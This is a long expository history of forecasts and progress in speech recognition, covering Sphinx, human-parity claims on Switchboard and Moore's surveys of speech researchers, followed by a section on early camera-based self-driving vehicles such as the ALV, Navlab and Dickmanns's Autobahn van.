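The commercial systems of the day simplified the problem further. IBM and Dragon sold dictation systems, mainly to people who could not type. A buyer had to read a script aloud, and the software then took hours to adapt to the buyer's voice. The buyer also had to pause after every word so that the software could detect where it ended. The Bell Labs system worked for any caller without training, but its vocabulary was ten digits, enough for a phone menu that asked people to "press or say one".

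The DARPA task removed the first two constraints and relaxed the third. The speech was continuous, the test speakers differed from the training speakers, and the vocabulary was about a thousand words, with a fixed grammar for questions about government resources. Lee asked his supervisor, Raj Reddy, if he could try hidden Markov models on it instead of expert rules. Reddy said he disagreed but would support him, and persuaded DARPA to have more recordings made for everyone. Lee could also use about 20 workstations, because the expert systems needed little computing power.

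Lee's basic system recognized 70% or 80% of the words, already more than the expert systems did. He then made three main changes. He added a module from Kiyohiro Shikano, a visiting researcher from Japan, that described each frame by its mel-cepstrum, a compact summary based on a logarithmic version of the spectrogram. He gave phonemes different models in different contexts, so the vowels in "bat" and "cat" could have separate models. He also replaced the grammar with statistics about pairs and triples of words, which made the search much faster. Accuracy, previously below 90%, reached 96%.

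The system became known as Sphinx, and expert knowledge contributed to its success. Building context into the model was Lee's own idea, but it relied on what he had learned about speech sounds from Zue and from Ron Cole, Zue's counterpart at Carnegie Mellon. Lee used this knowledge to choose the model's structure and estimated its parameters from the recordings.

An accuracy of 96% means a word error rate of about 4%. In November 2026 the best systems averaged about 4.4% on the main public leaderboard. That is close to the 1980s rate, but error rates are comparable only within one task, and researchers moved to harder speech whenever a task became easy. *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues, 2016) lists the tasks in order as the thousand-word task, newspaper articles read aloud, broadcast news and finally telephone conversations.

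### Deep networks and audio from the web

The best-known telephone task is Switchboard, a collection of 1990s calls in which strangers discuss an assigned topic. *The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* (2015) reports an error rate of 19.3% for a Cambridge University system in 2000. IBM's winning system in a 2004 evaluation had an error rate of 15.2%, at the height of the older technology. That technology used statistical formulas called Gaussian mixtures to score how well each frame fitted each state. By 2015, IBM had reached 8.0% with deep neural networks.

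At first the networks replaced only those formulas. A network received a stretch of sound and estimated which state each frame belonged to, while the hidden Markov model still handled the timing. Researchers then used networks in the language model too, where they could use much more context than the previous two words.

Few experts expected deep networks to transform speech recognition. Microsoft began its deep-network speech project in 2009. Peter Lee, who later ran Microsoft Research, told TechRadar in *Microsoft Cortana* that he would have killed the project as "completely ridiculous", and that all the top researchers would have supported him. Within a year and a half the project had transformed the field. If leading researchers held that view in 2009, their forecasts are unlikely to have allowed for the method's success.

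Newer systems often do without the hidden Markov model and use a single network to convert sound directly into text. The network learns from huge collections of transcribed recordings, many of them from the web. The system in *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (Saon, Kurata and colleagues, 2017) learned from about 1,975 hours of speech, while Parakeet, a recent model from NVIDIA, learned from about 120,000 hours, roughly sixty times as much. Whisper writes its transcript one piece at a time, predicting each piece from the sound and the text so far. The earlier text helps when the sound is unclear, but Whisper can also produce fluent sentences that nobody spoke.

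### Forecasts by Gates, Lee and Huang

| Forecaster | Made | Forecast | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bill Gates | 1995 | Computers can decipher arbitrary sentences | 2005 |
| Bill Gates | October 1997 | Speech recognition is good enough to be a standard part of the interface | 2007 |
| Kai-Fu Lee | Repeatedly, probably 1998–2005 | Full speech recognition | 2003–2010 |
| Xuedong Huang | December 2015 | Computers recognize speech as well as people do | 2018–2020 |

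Gates made the 1995 forecast in his book *The Road Ahead*, and Elon University reproduces the passage with page numbers. He wrote that commands such as "Call my sister" already worked and that arbitrary sentences would become possible "in the next 10 years". In 2005 the best systems still had error rates of around 20% to 30%, according to Harrington and colleagues. Whether Gates was wrong depends on how accurate recognition must be to count as "possible".

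The 1997 forecast is clearer but has a weaker source. Schreiber's *Bill Gates' predictions about speech recognition* quotes it and dates it 1 October 1997, but does not say where Gates said it. If the quotation is genuine, Gates was too optimistic. *Progress & Prospects in Speech Technology*, a timeline by the speech researcher Roger Moore, records that Larry Page of Google admitted in March 2014 that speech recognition was "not very good".

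Lee recalled repeatedly telling Gates that full speech recognition was five years away, according to a summary of *Machine Learning and Speech Recognition with Kai-Fu Lee*. He worked at Microsoft from 1998 to 2005, so the deadlines probably fell between 2003 and 2010. Each time he repeated the forecast, he pushed the deadline later, and the repeated surveys of speech researchers can show whether others did the same.

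Huang had been optimistic too as a graduate student in China in the early 1980s, when he thought he could solve Chinese dictation in his doctoral thesis. Business Insider India's *Microsoft built technology that's better than a human at understanding a conversation* (2016) dates his later forecast of "four to five years" to December 2015. That same month, in Microsoft's *Speak, hear, talk*, he said three years. Soon afterward, in TechRadar's *Machine language*, he again said three years, for typical phone conversations. Microsoft announced human parity in October 2016, ten months after the first of these statements. His colleague Geoffrey Zweig said they had moved faster than they anticipated.

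When Microsoft announced parity, its research chief, Harry Shum, said that understanding the real meaning of speech was "much further down the road". Huang, also at Microsoft, predicted in 2017 that breakthroughs in perception, including speech and vision, would come before those in reasoning and acquiring knowledge. Speech recognition did come before reasoning, but it is much less clear whether vision, including the vision needed to drive a car, did too.

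### Human parity on recorded telephone calls

To claim parity, Microsoft needed a human error rate. Researchers had long quoted 4%, but Xiong and colleagues traced this figure to a "personal communication" whose basis they could not establish, so they measured the rate themselves. A commercial firm already transcribed Microsoft's recordings every week, with one person typing and another correcting. One week the researchers added the test calls without comment.

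The test's two parts are Switchboard, which has calls between strangers, and CallHome, in which friends and relatives talk about whatever they like. Saon and colleagues at IBM then measured human performance again. They used three experienced transcribers, and a fourth checked each one's work. These are the error rates of the best of the three.

| | Switchboard | CallHome |
|---|---|---|
| Professionals, measured by Microsoft | 5.9% | 11.3% |
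| Microsoft's system | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| Best professional, measured by IBM | 5.1% | 6.8% |
| IBM's system, 2017 | 5.5% | 10.3% |

Microsoft's lead on Switchboard was tiny. That part of the test has about 21,400 words, so a tenth of a percentage point is about 21 words. By IBM's figures, neither system had reached parity, and on CallHome IBM's own system made about 50% more errors than the best transcriber. IBM's researchers considered parity attainable on Switchboard but called it "a distant dream" for CallHome.

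The human error rates differ partly because the people transcribing worked differently. IBM's transcribers spent 12 to 14 hours on each hour of speech and listened to it three or four times before the final check. Microsoft measured professionals doing their ordinary work. Neither standard is obviously right, since a person in a conversation usually hears each sentence once. In August 2017 Huang announced parity again, with an error rate of 5.1% on Switchboard, the same as IBM's best transcriber.

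The change of standard may explain most of Huang's apparent pessimism. At the end of 2015, the best published error rate on Switchboard was 8.0%, and the accepted human rate was 4%. Huang believed that errors fell by 15% to 20% a year. At that pace, halving the rate would take 3.1 to 4.3 years, close to what he predicted, but reaching the revised human rate of 5.9% would take less than two. He may not have reasoned this way, but parity came early at least partly because people turned out to be less accurate than he had thought.

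His rate of improvement was too high for most of the period. If the error rate on Switchboard had fallen by 15% a year from 2000, it would have been below 2% by 2015. It actually fell by about 6% a year, and the pace reached 17% only between 2015 and 2017.

A more basic objection is that doing well on one test does not show that a system recognizes speech well in general. Saon and colleagues noted that 36 of the 40 Switchboard test speakers also appear in the training data, and that their models were very good at memorizing how those people talked. Microsoft's system was also expensive to run and could not transcribe speech in real time, according to Xconomy's *The Journey to a Machine That Transcribes Speech as Well as Humans* (2016).

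### Accuracy in 2025 and 2026

*Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) is a broader test that compares 86 systems on audiobooks, meetings, earnings calls, parliamentary speeches and other recordings. In March 2026 the lowest average error rate was 5.42% for short English recordings and 7.32% for long ones. By November the lowest average for short recordings had fallen to about 4.4%, with about 2% for speech read aloud and 5% to 12% for spontaneous speech.

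Some of this accuracy is specific to the tests. Lebryk, Ayllon and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models*, studied recordings from the European Parliament whose official transcripts contain mistakes. When a speaker says "Thank you Mr. President" and the official transcript omits it, the highest-scoring open models often omit it too. When the researchers silenced a number in a recording, models could still produce the missing number. The same models could transcribe a disputed phrase correctly from a short clip alone, and they behaved better with new speakers, so they can recognize speech, though not as well as their scores suggest.

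**Noise** is less of a problem than it was in 1998. de Oliveira and colleagues asked 20 people to transcribe noisy recordings, which they could pause and replay. The people got 85.6% of the words right, Parakeet 95.0% and a version of Whisper 94.1%. Two older models got 70.2% and 58.2%, so the advantage over people is recent. But *Conducting Mission-Critical Voice Experiments with Automated Speech Recognition and Crowdsourcing* (2025) reports that people did best overall on emergency radio speech with transmission errors, although a system based on Whisper beat them under one type of compression when the errors came in short bursts.

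Accents still cause errors in good recording conditions. Harrington and colleagues tested a system on recordings of 13 young men from Bradford and Leicester, in England, who spoke into neck-worn microphones in a quiet room. Errors made up about 10% of the transcripts, compared with the same system's average of 6.67% on the leaderboard. The true gap is probably wider, because the researchers counted a mistake spanning several words as one error. Most substitutions changed the meaning. The system also produced text for 57 of the 69 passages that the researchers could not make out, without marking the words as guesses.

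**Overlapping speakers** are harder still. *MS-Bench* (He, Zi and colleagues, 2026) tested seven systems on meetings, podcasts, dinner parties and similar recordings with 2 to 14 speakers. The best had a word error rate of 22.5%. The rate of wrongly recognized words was 27 to 39 percentage points higher when other people talked during at least half of an utterance than when nobody talked over it. The systems usually detected that someone was speaking, but they attributed only 31% to 63% of the overlapped speech to the right person. *The SLT 2026 SmartGlasses Challenge* (2026) found a smaller effect in two-person conversations, where the average character error rate rose from 8.6% with almost no overlap to 14.2% with the most. People also struggle when everyone talks at once, so these results alone do not show that machines are worse than humans.

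### Demonstration, parity and routine use

| Milestone date | Year | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | 1976 | Harpy handled connected speech with a thousand-word vocabulary, after tuning to each speaker |
| Demonstration | 1988 | Sphinx did so for people it had not trained on |
| Parity | 2016 or 2017 | Microsoft matched professional transcribers on Switchboard, by its own human figure and then by IBM's |
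| Routine use | About 2015 | Voice commands and short dictation |
| Routine use | By 2025 | Transcripts of ordinary conversations |

The routine-use dates are the least certain. Moore records that Amazon's voice-controlled Echo speaker went on general sale in June 2015, and that a Stanford study found in August 2016 that speech recognition beat typing. Spoken commands and short messages therefore became ordinary at least a year before parity on conversation. People could keep their sentences simple and repeat them if necessary. Reliable transcripts of conversations took longer. By 2025 Lee's interviewer assumed that software would easily produce a transcript, and the British probation service now uses such software for its meetings. Official guidance still calls for a person to check the output in high-stakes work.

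In 1973, experts forecast a prototype talking typewriter in the mid-1980s. If Sphinx counts, the forecast was good, only a few years too early. But the experts had specified normal speech and a human typist's accuracy, and by that standard they were about thirty years too early.

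## Five surveys of speech researchers, 1997 to 2021

Kai-Fu Lee kept pushing back the date for full speech recognition. His colleagues' expectations are better documented, because Roger Moore surveyed them five times in 24 years. Moore ran the surveys at Automatic Speech Recognition and Understanding (ASRU), a workshop that the engineering society IEEE holds every two years and leading researchers in the field attend.

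The first survey took place in 1997, the year Dragon and IBM began selling dictation software that did not need a pause after every word. Moore (2005) explains in *Results from a Survey of Attendees at ASRU 1997 and 2003* that attendees received a sheet with twelve statements and wrote next to each the year they thought it would become true, or an X for "never". Some statements were practical, such as most new PCs having dictation software. Others were far-fetched, such as people missing work because they were hoarse from talking all day, and buying keyboards as an alternative.

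Every six years, Moore put the same twelve statements to the attendees and usually added new ones. *Progress and Prospects for Spoken Language Technology* (Moore and Marxer, 2023) gives these combined results for the original twelve.

| Survey | Respondents | Median year | Years ahead | "Never" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 81 | 2010 | 13 | 17% |
| 2003 | 105 | 2020 | 17 | 22% |
| 2009 | 127 | 2028 | 19 | 28% |
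| 2015 | 61 | 2025 | 10 | 17% |
| 2021 | 21 | 2030 | 9 | 2% |

The "never" column overstates the respondents' pessimism. In each of the first four surveys, about half or more of the "never" answers came from two statements, the one about hoarse workers and one saying that there would be no more need for speech research. Without these two, the share of "never" would be about 8% in 1997, 17% in 2009 and 8% in 2015. It would still rise and then fall, but at a much lower level.

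### The receding horizon

The 1997 results were so negative that attendees agreed not to publish them, because they feared the effect on funding agencies. In 2003 people felt secure enough to publish both sets of results. But only 4 of the 105 respondents that year were willing to comment on their answers under their own names, compared with 18 of 81 in 1997.

In the six years between the 1997 and 2003 surveys, the median date forecast for the scenarios moved ten years later. By 2009 it had moved another eight, and Moore (2011), in *Progress and prospects for speech technology*, concluded that the future generally seemed no nearer than before. One respondent in 1997 had answered every statement with "in 10 years", adding that this had been valid 25 years earlier and would remain valid for the next 25.

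The pattern is clearer in single statements. This table shows how many years ahead the median date was in each survey.

| Statement | 1997 | 2003 | 2009 | 2015 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voice control in cars is as common as power windows | 10 | 9 | 11 | 10 | 9 |
| Most automated phone systems accept speech, beyond digits | 5 | 5 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| TV captions are automatic and pervasive | 13 | 9 | 11 | 8 | 4 |
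| Courts, parliaments and the like use automatic transcripts | 23 | 17 | 21 | 15 | 9 |

Over the 24 years of surveys, respondents kept predicting that voice control in cars was about ten years away. The expected wait for automatic transcripts shortened, but by only 14 years. Attendees in 1997 also expected companies to adopt speech recognition in their phone systems to cut costs, perhaps without giving callers a choice, with a median date of 2002. Ten years after that date, according to a trade survey in Moore's timeline, only 18% of the call centers that answered with an automated system used speech recognition with it.

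Moore saw strong evidence that people put most hard problems a fixed distance into the future. In both 1997 and 2003, the most common answers were about ten years after the survey. Different people answered each time, so this does not show that individuals kept postponing their own forecasts, as Lee did. It seems more likely that researchers said "about ten years" when they believed they could solve a hard problem. In 2009, respondents who had spent longer in the field were neither more nor less optimistic.

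Moore and Marxer's table gives a median of 2010 for TV captions in the 1997 survey but lists it as 3 years ahead, which is almost certainly a misprint for 13. The 2005 paper reports means instead of medians, so it provides only an indirect check. Its mean is 2031, with one answer of 3001 and 8% "never". If all 81 people responded to this statement, about 75 of them gave a year, and leaving out the answer of 3001 lowers the mean to about 2018. That fits a median of 2010 much better than one of 2000. With the corrected figure, captions came closer between 1997 and 2003, from 13 years away to 9, whereas the misprint makes them appear to move further away, from 3 years to 9.

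The same answer of 3001 also distorts the 2005 paper's finding that the average date for captions had moved from 30 years away to 15. Without that answer, the average moved from about 21 years away to 15.

The predicted dates stopped moving later at some point between 2009 and 2015. In an earlier paper, also titled *Progress and Prospects for Spoken Language Technology*, Moore and Marxer suggest two reasons: the launch of Apple's voice assistant Siri in 2011 and the growing impact of deep learning. Few respondents had expected the impact of deep learning. In 2003, Moore added a statement that most speech recognizers would have completely abandoned hidden Markov models. The median answer was 2040, and 41% said "never". Another new statement was about abandoning n-grams, the language models that predict each word from the previous few, and 47% said "never". By 2021 nobody said "never" to either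 statement, and the median dates were 2025 and 2030 respectively. The respondents of 2003 were experts in the existing methods, and many apparently assumed that any progress would have to come from improving them.

### Transcription and conversation

Two of the original statements concerned tasks that people do well. One was that speech recognition would be as accurate as the average human transcriber. The other was that someone could talk to an automatic chat line by phone for more than ten minutes without realizing it wasn't human.

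| Survey | Transcription: median | "Never" | Conversation: median | "Never" | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 2020 | 9% | 2050 | 30% | 30 |
| 2003 | 2030 | 19% | 2050 | 34% | 20 |
| 2009 | 2035 | 19% | 2050 | 36% | 15 |
| 2015 | 2030 | 4% | 2035 | 5% | 5 |
| 2021 | 2030 | 0% | 2030 | 0% | 0 |

In 1997, speech researchers expected accurate transcription to arrive a generation before convincing conversation. Lee had expected the same order in the 1980s, but AI experts in 1973 had expected a talking tutor before dictation.

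By 2009, the gap had halved because researchers had become more pessimistic about transcription. Its date had slipped by 15 years, while the date for conversation had stayed at 2050. After 2009, the gap shrank because the date for conversation moved 20 years earlier and the date for transcription only 5. Moore and Marxer attribute the new optimism about conversation in 2021 to large language models, but the biggest single change came between 2009 and 2015, before those models existed.

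Part of that change came from a drop in "never" answers, which are counted as later than any date when calculating the median. In 2009, 36% of respondents answered "never" to the conversation statement, so the median of 2050 was the year by which about 78% of those who gave a date expected the statement to come true. When most of the "never" answers disappeared, the median would have moved earlier even if everyone else had kept the same date.

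**Transcription** came earlier than any of the medians, if Microsoft's result on recorded telephone calls in 2016 or 2017 counts. In that case, the 1997 forecast was three or four years too late, and the later forecasts were further off, despite being made closer to the event. The respondents of 2021 could have known about Microsoft's result for years, but their median was still 2030, nine years away. The statement does not specify a kind of speech, so they may have had in mind everything that a transcriber may have to deal with, including strong accents and several people talking at once. On that stricter reading, 2030 may turn out to be a reasonable forecast.

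**Conversation** is harder to judge. UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans* reports that language models pass as human in typed exchanges lasting five or even fifteen minutes. But the statement was about a telephone call, in which the machine also needs a convincing voice and good timing. The caller, however, has no particular reason to be suspicious, while the judge in a Turing test is trying to find the machine.

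In 2025, listeners could still tell most voice systems from people in recordings. In *Human or Machine?* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026), volunteers held spoken conversations with nine voice systems, and 397 people judged from these and other recordings whether one of the speakers was a person or a machine. Listeners took the systems for human in 7% to 31% of trials, depending on the system, and took real people for human in 87% of trials in English and 70% in Chinese. The systems came close to people in logic and in remembering what had been said, but they were weaker in rhythm, stress and emotion, and they lacked hesitations such as "um". The conversations lasted only 20 to 60 seconds, and the researchers had evened out the pauses, so the machines would probably have done worse in a live call.

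The test closest to the survey's statement used live video calls. In *The DeepSpeak-Agentic Dataset*, Barrington, Bohacek and Farid (2026) paired 200 people with AI agents that had a face and a voice and were instructed to present themselves as human. The conversations averaged about 13 minutes of speech. Nobody told the participants in advance that they would be talking to an AI. Afterward, 80.5% said they had realized this within 10 seconds, another 13% within 30 seconds, and 1% said they had never realized.

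Those results may understate what a machine could do on the telephone. The cue participants mentioned most was unnatural movement, which a caller cannot see. The agents also took 3.8 seconds to reply on average, while people talking face to face leave a gap of about a quarter of a second. The researchers asked participants how long they had taken to realize that the other party was an AI, which revealed that it was one. Some participants may therefore have remembered being less fooled than they were, much as Fischhoff and Beyth's students remembered being better forecasters than they had been.

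Newer systems are more convincing, at least for short periods. In October 2026 Tavus, which had supplied some of the agents for that study, announced that 48% of people believed they had talked to a real person after a one-minute video call with its new model. 张 (2026), in the Chinese newspaper article *首次通过“视频图灵测试”，新AI模型在视频对话中的表现几可乱真*, gives the numbers as 26 of 54 people and says that the previous system fooled only 2.4% in the same test. This was the company's own test, and the calls lasted one minute rather than ten. The same month, the payments company Block released a voice model that listens while it talks, interrupts, and laughs in mid-sentence. But Croucher (2026), in *The robotic voice was a safety feature. Now it's gone*, notes that it is a research preview with hand-picked demonstrations.

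None of these tests shows a machine fooling most people for ten minutes by voice. If that is the standard, and Microsoft's result counts for transcription, the actual gap is already about ten years, longer than respondents expected in 2015 or 2021 but so far shorter than they expected in the first three surveys. But the statement is only that such a conversation "is possible". Two of the 200 people on the video calls never noticed anything, so on the loosest reading it has already come true.

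### Milestones that people bypass

Another original statement was that booking airline tickets by voice over the telephone, with no human agent, would be the norm. The median dates in the five surveys were 2007, 2010, 2022, 2032 and 2030. The share of respondents answering "never" rose from 5% in 1997 to 41% in 2015, then fell back to 5% in 2021. Respondents attributed the trend up to 2015 to web booking, which people found easier, rather than to growing technical difficulty.

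The same shift happened in call centers. In a 2009 industry report included in Moore's timeline, 42% of respondents used the internet instead of the phone, 40% avoided speech systems whenever possible, and only 25% said they would be happy to use one again.

A milestone can therefore be bypassed. Machines may become able to do a task by the forecast date but never be used for it routinely, because a better way of getting the same result has appeared. Many respondents in 2015 made this point about speech technology in general, noting that other interfaces may perform better or offer more privacy. A survey answer of "never" can mean either that machines will not manage the task or that people will not want them to.

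Availability and use also differed for dictation. In 1997 many attendees firmly believed that most PCs would have dictation software, but wondered how many people would use it. Microsoft included speech recognition in Windows Vista in January 2007. Since most new PCs ran Windows, the statement that more than half of new PCs have dictation was arguably true within a year or two. Respondents in 2009 nevertheless gave a median date of 2015, perhaps because they took "have dictation" to mean something that worked well enough to use.

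### Kurzweil's dates

In 2003, Moore also added six statements based on predictions that the inventor Ray Kurzweil had published in books in 1990 and 1999.

| Statement | Kurzweil | Median in 2003 | Median in 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering machines converse with callers to find out what they want and how urgent it is | 2000s | 2015 | 2030 |
| Translating telephones let people talk without a common language | 2000s | 2030 | 2034 |
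| People create most text by speaking | 2009 | 2100 | 2050 |
| Most routine business is between a person and a virtual personality | 2009 | 2043 | 2070 |
| Most interaction with computers is through gestures and spoken conversation | 2019 | 2053 | 2050 |
| Pocket-sized listening machines for people with hearing loss are common | 2019 | 2020 | 2026 |

The researchers were less optimistic than Kurzweil about every statement, usually by decades. They were right to doubt his prediction that people would create most text by speaking in 2009. One respondent in 2015 pointed out that better recognition would not be enough, because many people struggle to put their thoughts into clear spoken sentences.

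The researchers may have been too cautious about translation. In December 2014, Microsoft launched Skype Translator, which let two people without a common language talk on a call, though only in a few languages and with mistakes. The launch came some years later than Kurzweil predicted but about 15 years earlier than the median date in the 2003 survey. In the 2015 survey nobody answered "never", but the median was still 2035. Respondents may have been waiting for a translator that worked well in any language, although the statement does not require one.

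Other people outside the workshop were also more optimistic. In 2008 Gates said Microsoft expected more internet searches by speech than by typing within five years. In 2015 Moore asked researchers when speech would replace text-based web search, which is a stronger claim. The median answer was 2061, and 44% said "never". *Progress and Prospects for Spoken Language Technology* (Moore, Li and Liao, 2016) reports a survey in which members of the public were more optimistic than the experts, though most still preferred typing to talking. They mentioned accuracy, privacy and the need for an internet connection as the main obstacles.

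### How far to trust the answers

The optimistic results of 2021 come from only 21 people. Each accounts for nearly 5% of the answers, so a "never" share of 5% is one person. The 21 were not a random sample of the field, and even if they had been, the field's median could easily lie anywhere between the 6th and the 16th answer when sorted by date. The number of respondents had already fallen by half in 2015, despite record attendance at the workshop, and Moore and Marxer did not know whether people were reluctant to give their opinions or just busy. If pessimists stopped answering, the results would become more optimistic even if nobody changed their mind. However, 62% of respondents in 2021 gave their names, which suggests that they took the questions seriously.

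The answers also cluster on round numbers. Each of the first four surveys had a peak at 2050, so the date for conversation, which did not change between 1997 and 2009, may have meant little more than "a long time from now". In 2021, 21 of the 30 medians were years ending in 0 or 5, and seven were 2030, including those for transcription and conversation. Their matching medians show that respondents no longer expected a long wait between the two, but are weak evidence that they expected both in the same year.

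Some answers were jokes or protests. In 1997 one respondent said the need for speech research had ended in 1984, and in 2003 another gave the year 10000 as an answer. Such answers can distort a mean while barely affecting a median. Between the 1997 and 2003 surveys, the mean date for the original twelve statements moved one year earlier, from 2056 to 2055, while the median moved ten years later.

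## Early self-driving research and the perception problem, 1984 to 1997

While speech researchers were replacing hand-written rules with statistics, engineers in Pittsburgh, Denver and Munich were building vehicles that used cameras to follow roads. By 1995 one had crossed the United States and another had driven from Bavaria to Denmark, each steering itself nearly all the way. A person still had to sit behind the wheel, mainly because the vehicles could not reliably identify what was around them.

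### What a driving machine must do

A self-driving car has to perceive its surroundings, predict how they will change, plan a path, and control its steering and speed. If a cyclist is riding ahead, the car must find the cyclist in its sensor data and estimate the distance. It must then predict where the cyclist will be in two seconds, choose between slowing down and passing, and steer and adjust its speed to match. A mistake in perception undermines every later step, because a plan made for an empty lane is dangerous if a cyclist is in it.

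The early vehicles did little prediction. Carnegie Mellon University's robot van, the Navlab, stopped and waited if a jogger blocked its path. Steering was fairly ordinary control engineering, in which a program measured how far the vehicle had strayed from its planned path and looked up a correction. Perception was much harder, and Thorpe, Hebert and colleagues (1991) noted in *Toward Autonomous Driving* that it was still an obstacle to building autonomous vehicles.

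### The Autonomous Land Vehicle

DARPA paid for the Autonomous Land Vehicle (ALV) as part of its Strategic Computing Initiative, which set a schedule of public demonstrations. Martial Hebert, now dean of Carnegie Mellon's School of Computer Science, joined the project at the university in 1984. He said on the robotics podcast Automated (*Martial Hebert on Why Self-Driving Cars Took So Long*, 2026) that DARPA's deeper aim was to find a task so hard that it would force a revolution in computing. If he is right, DARPA chose driving partly because it was difficult, although the agency may still have expected quick results.

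The aerospace company Martin Marietta built the Autonomous Land Vehicle near Denver. It had eight driven wheels, a diesel engine, a color camera and a laser scanner that measured distances. *Video Road-Following for the Autonomous Land Vehicle* (Turk, Morgenthaler and colleagues, 1987) reports that the vehicle followed a paved road for 4.5 km at up to 10 km/h in June 1986, and that in October it steered around obstacles and reached 20 km/h on a stretch without any.

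The vision program mainly had to separate road from everything else. The engineers had noticed that the pavement was bluish and the dirt beside it reddish, so the program subtracted each pixel's blue value from its red value. Suppose a patch of pavement has a red value of 90 and a blue value of 110, and a patch of dirt has 140 and 90. If the program halves the difference, the pavement scores −10 and the dirt +25, so a threshold of +10 classifies both correctly.

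Shadows can cause this method to classify dirt as road. If a bush cuts the light on the dirt to a fifth, the dirt's red and blue values fall to 28 and 18, its score falls to +5, and the program classifies it as road. Dividing by total brightness would help, because blue makes up 39% of the dirt's red and blue light in both sun and shade. But this assumes that light in the shade has the same mix of colors as direct sunlight. Turk and colleagues found that their version of this correction worked well in very sunny conditions, but that simple subtraction was the most reliable method overall. Dirt on the road, patches of new tarmac and reflections from a low sun also caused problems.

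The program then had to work out where the road was in three dimensions. A single camera image gives only directions, so the program assumed that the ground was flat. For example, a camera 2.5 meters above flat ground looks down at an angle of about 7 degrees to a point 20 meters ahead. If the vehicle's body rocks by one degree, the same calculation puts the point at about 17.5 or 23.3 meters, depending on the direction. The ALV's body rocked on its undercarriage, so the edges of a straight road could appear to converge or diverge. Another method allowed for hills by assuming that the road had a constant width. But if the program had misclassified a strip of dirt as road, the road looked wider, and the method calculated that it went uphill.

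Each image took just over two seconds to process, during which the vehicle covered about 11 meters at 20 km/h. Turk and colleagues report that the vehicle travelled up to 18 meters between images at top speed, which implies that the gap could exceed three seconds. Because computers were too slow for the camera to control the steering directly, the program joined successive descriptions of the road into a path, which the vehicle followed using its position sensors.

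DARPA ended the ALV's development after a successful demonstration in 1987. According to a history quoted in FreakTakes' *An Interview with Chuck Thorpe on CMU*, Takeo Kanade of Carnegie Mellon told a review panel that the program was "too much demo-driven". He objected that Martin Marietta spent much of its effort looking for existing techniques that would get it through the next demonstration. DARPA dropped the milestones and kept funding Carnegie Mellon.

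### Sidewalks and a park path in Pittsburgh

Carnegie Mellon's first outdoor robot for the project was the Terregator, a six-wheeled vehicle about the size of a desk. The Associated Press's *6 Questions For Carnegie Mellon Autonomous Car Prof* reports that it moved at a few centimeters per second in 1984. By the end of 1986 it was following the campus sidewalks at 10 centimeters per second using a map, according to Thorpe and Kanade's *1986 Year End Report for Road Following at Carnegie Mellon* (1987).

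This was similar to the walk to the tobacconist that Donald Michie had judged harder for a machine than a flight to the moon, and stairs did cause a problem. At one point on the route, concrete stairs stood next to a concrete bicycle ramp and a grassy slope. The camera could not tell the stairs from the ramp because both were gray, and the laser scanner could not tell the ramp from the grass because both were smooth. The program had to combine data from both to identify the ramp, the only surface that was both gray and smooth.

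The Navlab was a Chevrolet van that carried its own computers and researchers. In 1986 it drove along a narrow, winding asphalt path in a park next to the campus. The researchers collected video of the path in sun, rain and falling leaves, after dusk, and even during a partial solar eclipse, and tested their program on the hardest images. The program handled each image in three steps:

1. It compared every pixel with several typical road colors and several typical colors of the surroundings, so that sunlit and shaded asphalt could both count as road.
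2. It let the pixels vote on where the road was. A road-colored pixel added votes to every road position that would include it, and the position with the most votes won.
3. It recalculated the typical colors from the road it had just found, ready for the next image.

To keep the vote simple, the program assumed that the road was straight, flat and of constant width, so it had to find only the road's direction and its distance to one side. These assumptions were false over any long stretch, but Thorpe and Kanade thought the resulting errors were worth accepting. A few misclassified pixels could make a program that also looked for bends and slopes detect a sharp turn that wasn't there, but they would barely change the result of a vote.

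They reported a failure rate close to zero. The remaining failures happened when leaves or snow covered the path, when the sun suddenly came out, or when sunlight and shadow differed in brightness by more than the camera could record. Changing light remained a problem for years. *Color Vision for Road Following* (Crisman and Thorpe, 1990) describes a fast program for roads in sun and shadow under constant light, and a slower one that could cope with the sun going in and out of clouds.

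The Navlab moved at 10 centimeters per second, which Thorpe and Kanade called "a slow shuffle". Making a simple map of obstacles from one laser scan took about five seconds, during which the van moved half a meter. At highway speed it would have moved over 100 meters. Thorpe and Kanade said they had deliberately put competence before speed, and the path was narrow and winding. If the Navlab is the 1986 Carnegie Mellon truck that Andrej Karpathy counts among the first demonstrations of self-driving, that demonstration took place at well below walking pace.

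### Dickmanns and the model of the road

In 1987, a van built by Ernst Dickmanns and colleagues at the Bundeswehr University drove itself along the Autobahn near Munich at up to 96 km/h, more than 250 times the Navlab's speed. Dickmanns came from control engineering. *The development of machine vision for road vehicles in the last decade* (Dickmanns, 2002) contrasts his approach to vision with that of the American researchers, who drew on ideas about biological vision and developed special computers for it.

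The program started from a model of the road and the car instead of examining the whole image to find out what was in it. A road's bends change gradually, so a few numbers can describe the lane, such as its width and how sharply it curves. A few more describe the car's distance from the middle of the lane, its direction and its speed. The program kept estimates of these numbers and corrected them with each new image.

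In a simplified example with invented figures, a car traveling at 25 meters per second takes an image every 0.08 seconds, so it moves 2 meters between images.

1. **Predict.** By the last estimate, the car was 0.30 meters left of the middle of the lane and pointing 0.02 radians (about one degree) to the left. After 2 meters it should be another 0.04 meters to the left, at 0.34 meters.
2. **Look.** The program calculates where the lane markings should appear in the next image if this is correct, and searches for edges only near those places.
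3. **Correct.** The edges it finds suggest that the car is really 0.40 meters to the left. Since any one measurement may be wrong, the program moves its estimate only part of the way, say to 0.37 meters. It also adjusts its estimates of the car's direction and the road's curve.

The program then steers according to the new estimates and starts again. This method, called recursive estimation, made the problem tractable. The camera produced about ten million pixel values a second, but the program had to process only small parts of each image. It could ignore the edge of a shadow that was not where a lane marking should be. It could also estimate distances with a single camera, from how far the car had moved between images.

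The method also relied on a simpler road. Dickmanns and Zapp (1987) described it in *A Curvature-based Scheme for Improving Road Vehicle Guidance by Computer Vision* as tailored to highways with good lane markings. An empty Autobahn has no joggers and gentler curves than a park path. The difference between the vehicle's speed and the Navlab's therefore reflects the choice of road as well as the quality of the method.

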